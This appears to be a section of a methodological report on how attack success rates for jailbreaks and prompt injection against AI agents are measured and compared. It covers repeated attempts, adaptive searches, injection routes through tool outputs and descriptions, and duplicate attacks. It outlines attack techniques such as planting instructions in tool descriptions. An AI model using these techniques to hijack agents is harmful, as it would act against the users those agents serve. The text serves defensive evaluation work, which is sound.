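Finding missed successes takes more work. The scorer labelled the other 941 trials failures, but one was a success. If a researcher reads 100 of these trials and finds no mistakes, up to about 3 per cent of the 941 could still be successes (with 95 per cent confidence). That would add about 28 successful attacks to the nine, so to report an ASR near 1 per cent, they would have to read far more than 100 of the apparent failures.

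## When two attack success rates can be compared

Even if scorers made no mistakes, two attack success rates (ASRs) could be useless for deciding which system is safer. For example, one researcher may have given the attacker a single try and another a hundred, or one may have tested an email assistant and another a banking agent.

### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are comparable. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR is a sound measurement of its own probability. Scoring errors violate the second condition, as do harmless prompts in a set meant to be harmful.

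Comparing a success rate based on the best of many attempts with one based on a single attempt does not show which attack is more effective, and a larger sample or a significance test would not help. Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a jailbreaking study by Huang and colleagues, whose method varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. It succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful prompts with Llama 2 13B Chat, while a rival method, which adds a string of characters to the prompt, succeeded on 31 per cent. But Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each prompt with their own method and scored the most promising one, whereas they generated only one with the rival method. A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

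Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repeating a prompt succeeds without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 unaltered prompts from an earlier evaluation, using Llama 2 7B Chat with the randomness set high. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier evaluation had reached 88 per cent on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and many of the others were far lower. The two evaluations used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks do little better than repeating the unaltered prompt.

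### What changes when the user has a task

The probability that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates depends on the criterion for success, the attacker's goals and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows. This is true for both jailbreaking and prompt injection, but the main additional factor in prompt injection is the user's task. A researcher who reports an ASR for prompt injection therefore has to state the criterion, the mix of user tasks, the attacker's goals and the number of attempts. Comparing two ASRs is safest when all four match.

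Changing the success criterion can change a rate severalfold, as WASP's two rates showed, and so can changing the attacker's goal, as Cui and colleagues found for harmless and prohibited injected tasks. The mix of user tasks can have a similar effect. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested a plain planted instruction on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in AgentDojo's four environments. It succeeded about 25 per cent of the time in Slack, 20 per cent in the bank and almost never in the office workspace or the travel agency. They used 20 pairs of tasks from each environment, so the average is about 11 per cent. But 560 of the 949 pairs in the full benchmark come from the office workspace, so if the rate in each environment stayed the same, the same model and attack would average about 6 per cent.

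Comparing success rates measured on different tasks can reverse the ranking of two attackers. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares its automated attacker with three others against Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI succeeded on 6 of 97 pairs, or 6.2 per cent. AutoDojo's attacker, which skips the office tasks, succeeded on 4 of 57, or 7.0 per cent, so it appears slightly stronger. But on the same 57 pairs, AutoPI succeeded on 6, or 10.5 per cent.

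### Repeated attempts

If an attack has probability p of succeeding, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a goal has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of achieving the goal at least once. The same weakness can therefore produce an ASR of 1 or 63 per cent, depending on whether the researcher counts the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved at least once.

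The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. It also gives wrong results if p is an average over goals of unequal difficulty. The table compares two sets of 100 goals, both with an average success rate of 1 per cent per attempt.

| Attempts at each goal | Goals achieved if each has a 1% chance per attempt | Goals achieved if one always succeeds and 99 never do |
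|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |

Real results fall between these extremes. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the formula would give 86 per cent after ten attempts. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or later attempts must have mostly repeated what had already failed.

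The spread of difficulty across prompts can also change while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's responses, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more prompts had a small chance of working instead of practically none. A researcher who looked only at the best of 49 tries would conclude that the model had become less safe.

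Hofer and colleagues report both kinds of rate for 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks. They used an automated search called TAP, in which one model proposes attack texts, another scores the results, and the search continues from the most promising texts. They ran four searches and tested each resulting text six times. These are the results for GPT-5, now an old model.

| Attack text | Share of trials that succeeded | Share of pairs with at least one success |
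|---|---|---|
| Tailored to each pair of tasks | 4.5% | About 14% |
| One text for many tasks | 4.7% | 30% |

The two attacks have similar rates in the first column, but the general text worked on about twice as many pairs as the tailored texts, which worked more reliably on the pairs where they succeeded. Hofer and colleagues describe the second column as success within four attempts, but four independent attempts at an average of 4.7 per cent could succeed on at most about 17.5 per cent of pairs. The 30 per cent is probably the share of pairs where any of the 24 tests succeeded.

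Attempts can also affect each other. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, June 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret by email. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never revealed the secret. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.05 per cent. But the assistant initially read emails in batches, and after a few obvious attacks it became more likely to treat the emails that followed as attacks. Irarrázaval had to change the setup so that the assistant read each email afresh. The assistant also had instructions not to reply to emails, so the result is weak evidence about assistants that normally do.

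An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. If the model always gives the same output to the same input, 100 attempts with the same text are no more likely to succeed than one.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attempt. Damianakis and Psounis count one run of the agent, Dziemian and colleagues count one chat, and Hofer and colleagues include an entire search that may query the model many times. Even giving two attackers the same number of runs may not be a fair test, because one may use much more computing per run. AutoPI uses about 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time per attempt, and one of its rivals uses about 14. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave each attacker the same amount of computing, including any used for training, in their main comparison.

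The same results can look alarming or reassuring depending on the unit. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a public test of 50 agents both as a 100 per cent attack success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats, or 4 per cent. The first figure is useful to a company worried about a persistent attacker, and the second better indicates how much effort an attack takes.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

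Many researchers test a defence by replaying a fixed set of attack texts that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker instead designs or adjusts the attack with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

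The automated methods all followed the same general loop of proposing an attack, trying it, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next proposal. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two defences, one that marks text by its source and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. An automated search raised the success rate to over 95 per cent against both. People checked the successful attacks to make sure none merely exploited the scorer.

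A low ASR against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because the test covers only the texts that somebody happened to include. A high ASR is much stronger evidence of a weakness, since one working attack proves that a weakness exists. A result against fixed attacks may still be useful to somebody who expects only careless attackers. Google DeepMind (2025) found that simple defences showed promise against basic, non-adaptive attacks.

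The rates in *The Attacker Moves Second* do not show which of the 12 defences is best. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack that seemed likely to break it. They also used different benchmarks and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They warn that the figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". A defence that takes a week to break is better than one that takes a minute, but both could have an ASR of 95 per cent in this kind of test.

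Fixed attacks can also understate the difference between two models. Damianakis and Psounis found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded on 10.4 per cent of pairs with Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. After up to 529 attempts per pair with the same version of AutoPI, the rates were 42.9 and 6.2 per cent. The gap clearly grew, although the exact ratio is uncertain because the two models were tested on different numbers of pairs.

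The term "adaptive" also needs explaining, because an attack may adapt to the model but not to a defence added around it. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on undefended Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them after adding one of three defences. Only 2.6 to 8.3 per cent worked again, depending on the defence. AutoPI had up to several hundred attempts to find each attack, but each attack was replayed only once against each defence, with no chance to adjust. Damianakis and Psounis therefore treat these rates as lower bounds. The defences should not be credited with the whole difference between these rates and those from the full search.

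An adaptive search can also miss a simple weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40 per cent of tool-use scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attacker that used only one technique, disguising planted text as a different part of the conversation, succeeded in 64 per cent of the same scenarios. The adaptive attacker had apparently not explored that technique thoroughly, so the 40 per cent figure understated the weakness.

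### Where the attack enters

An attack can reach an agent through an email, a web page, a tool's output or the description that tells the agent what a tool does. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested whether a ranking of models stays the same when the route changes. In May 2026 they gave 13 models AgentDojo tasks and placed identical attack text in either a tool's output or its description. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal and the success check the same.

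The order changed for 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 44.9 per cent. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so a model's rank on one route is poor evidence of its rank on the other. A swap between two models with nearly equal rates means little, but some of the differences were very large. These are average success rates for two models, both since superseded.

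| Model | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

For most models, testing only tool outputs would not have missed a weakness this large. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate for tool outputs with the higher of its two rates. The difference averaged 9.1 percentage points, with much of that coming from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, but the median was only 1.4. Predictions of the worse route in one AgentDojo environment, based on results from the other three, were correct 76.9 per cent of the time.

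The effect of a defence also depended on where the attack was placed. Repeating the user's instruction or marking untrusted text reduced successful attacks through tool outputs, but many more still succeeded through tool descriptions. A filter that examined the descriptions reduced both. Damianakis and Psounis cite a related finding from Anthropic that training a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted.

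An agent needs testing only on the routes an attacker could use. If a company writes all its tools itself, an outsider who can only send email cannot change a tool's description, so the relevant rate is the one for tool outputs. If the company later lets the agent install tools from strangers, that rate is no longer the right one. When two ASRs come from different routes, both can be accurate, but the difference between them reflects both how well the models resist attacks and how easy the routes are to exploit.

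The number of turns in a conversation also affects rankings. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns, and found that the two methods ranked the models differently. The study used chatbot safety prompts, so it does not show how rankings of agents would change.

### Many copies of one attack

A large collection of attacks may contain only a few distinct tricks. Suppose a test has 100 attack texts, of which 90 are rewordings of one trick and the other ten each use a different trick. Model A is vulnerable only to the common trick, and model B only to the other ten. The ASR is 90 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, even though B is vulnerable to ten times as many tricks. The rewordings also make the result look more precise than it is, because 90 versions of one trick are not 90 independent tests.

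Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates from their competition data, but only exact copies sent to the same model in the same scenario, so an attack with one changed comma would count as new. They also found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

A November 2026 study, described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), shows that duplicate attacks may weaken a defence as well as distort a score. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tried three new attacks on both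 copies.

The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The attack that hurt it most hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. That difference alone could be due to chance, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. The researchers think both attackers kept reusing tricks that had worked. Each attacker had a check to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

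Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding a new one. After two small models were trained with it, fixed attacks succeeded against them less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their texts over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so it had not become safer by giving up on tasks.

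Damianakis and Psounis measure variety directly. They classify each successful attack by which of 34 techniques its author used to construct the text, and report how many techniques succeeded at least once. They tested two methods against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, both with a limit of 529 attempts per pair. Refining one strong starting text succeeded on 67.0 per cent of pairs but with only 20 techniques, while trying every technique on the list succeeded on 42.9 per cent of pairs with 31 techniques. The first method gives a better idea of how often an attacker could succeed, and the second gives a better idea of how many kinds of weakness a developer has to fix.

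The count depends on the list, which the same two researchers drew up, and on the labels, which a language model assigned. The search for variety also stopped at the first success on each pair, so it may have missed techniques that would have worked later. Still, the count is harder to inflate than a measure of wording, because changing a few words does not create a new technique.

### What developers' figures can support

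Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish prompt injection results, and Damianakis and Psounis report that all three use the benchmark from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. In most of the benchmark's scenarios, an attack counts as failed if the agent discloses it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition.

Such a replay rate is not comparable with the 0.5 to 8.5 per cent that Dziemian and colleagues reported for the competition itself. The competition rates include every failed attempt, whereas the benchmark uses only attacks that had already succeeded against an earlier model, with up to nine selected per model and scenario.

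Two developers' results are comparable if they replay the same attacks with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which ran the competition. This is good evidence of how well the model resists those attacks, but weaker evidence of how well it would resist new ones. The organizers gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models. A developer that trained on them could lower its score without making the model equally resistant to other attacks.

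Developers also run adaptive tests, with their own scenarios and attackers. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, no attack on a coding agent succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. For the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. SecurityWeek reported that in Google DeepMind's tests of an email scenario, TAP succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. These models are all old now, but their results illustrate which comparisons are sound.

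| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, without safeguards (78.6%) and with them (57.1%) | Yes | Same model, interface and number of attempts, so the difference reflects the safeguards |
| Gemini 2.0 (99.8%) and Gemini 2.5 (53.6%) under TAP | Yes, for that scenario | Same kind of attack and same email scenario |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in coding (0%) and on a graphical interface (78.6%) | Only to compare the settings | The model is the same, but the tasks and routes differ |
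| Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts (78.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash after 150 (40%) | No | Different scenarios, attackers, routes and numbers of attempts |

The last pair would not be comparable even if both developers used 200 attempts. To learn which model is more robust, a researcher would have to run both on the same scenarios, with the same attacker and the same criterion. The researcher would leave each developer's safeguards on to help a customer choose between finished products, and turn them off to compare the models themselves.

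Dziemian and colleagues' competition comes closer to a common test, since 13 models faced the same scenarios and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Most models also had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. However, participants could choose where to focus their effort, and three models used extended reasoning while the others had it switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those three, had the highest ASR at 8.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is too large to dismiss, but the two models were also configured differently. Small gaps in the middle of the ranking deserve little weight.

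Shared tests also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring close to the best possible result. A test cannot rank two models if no attack succeeds against either. If each has resisted 100 independent attacks, the true attack success rate for either could be as high as about 3 per cent, and one could be many times more vulnerable than the other.
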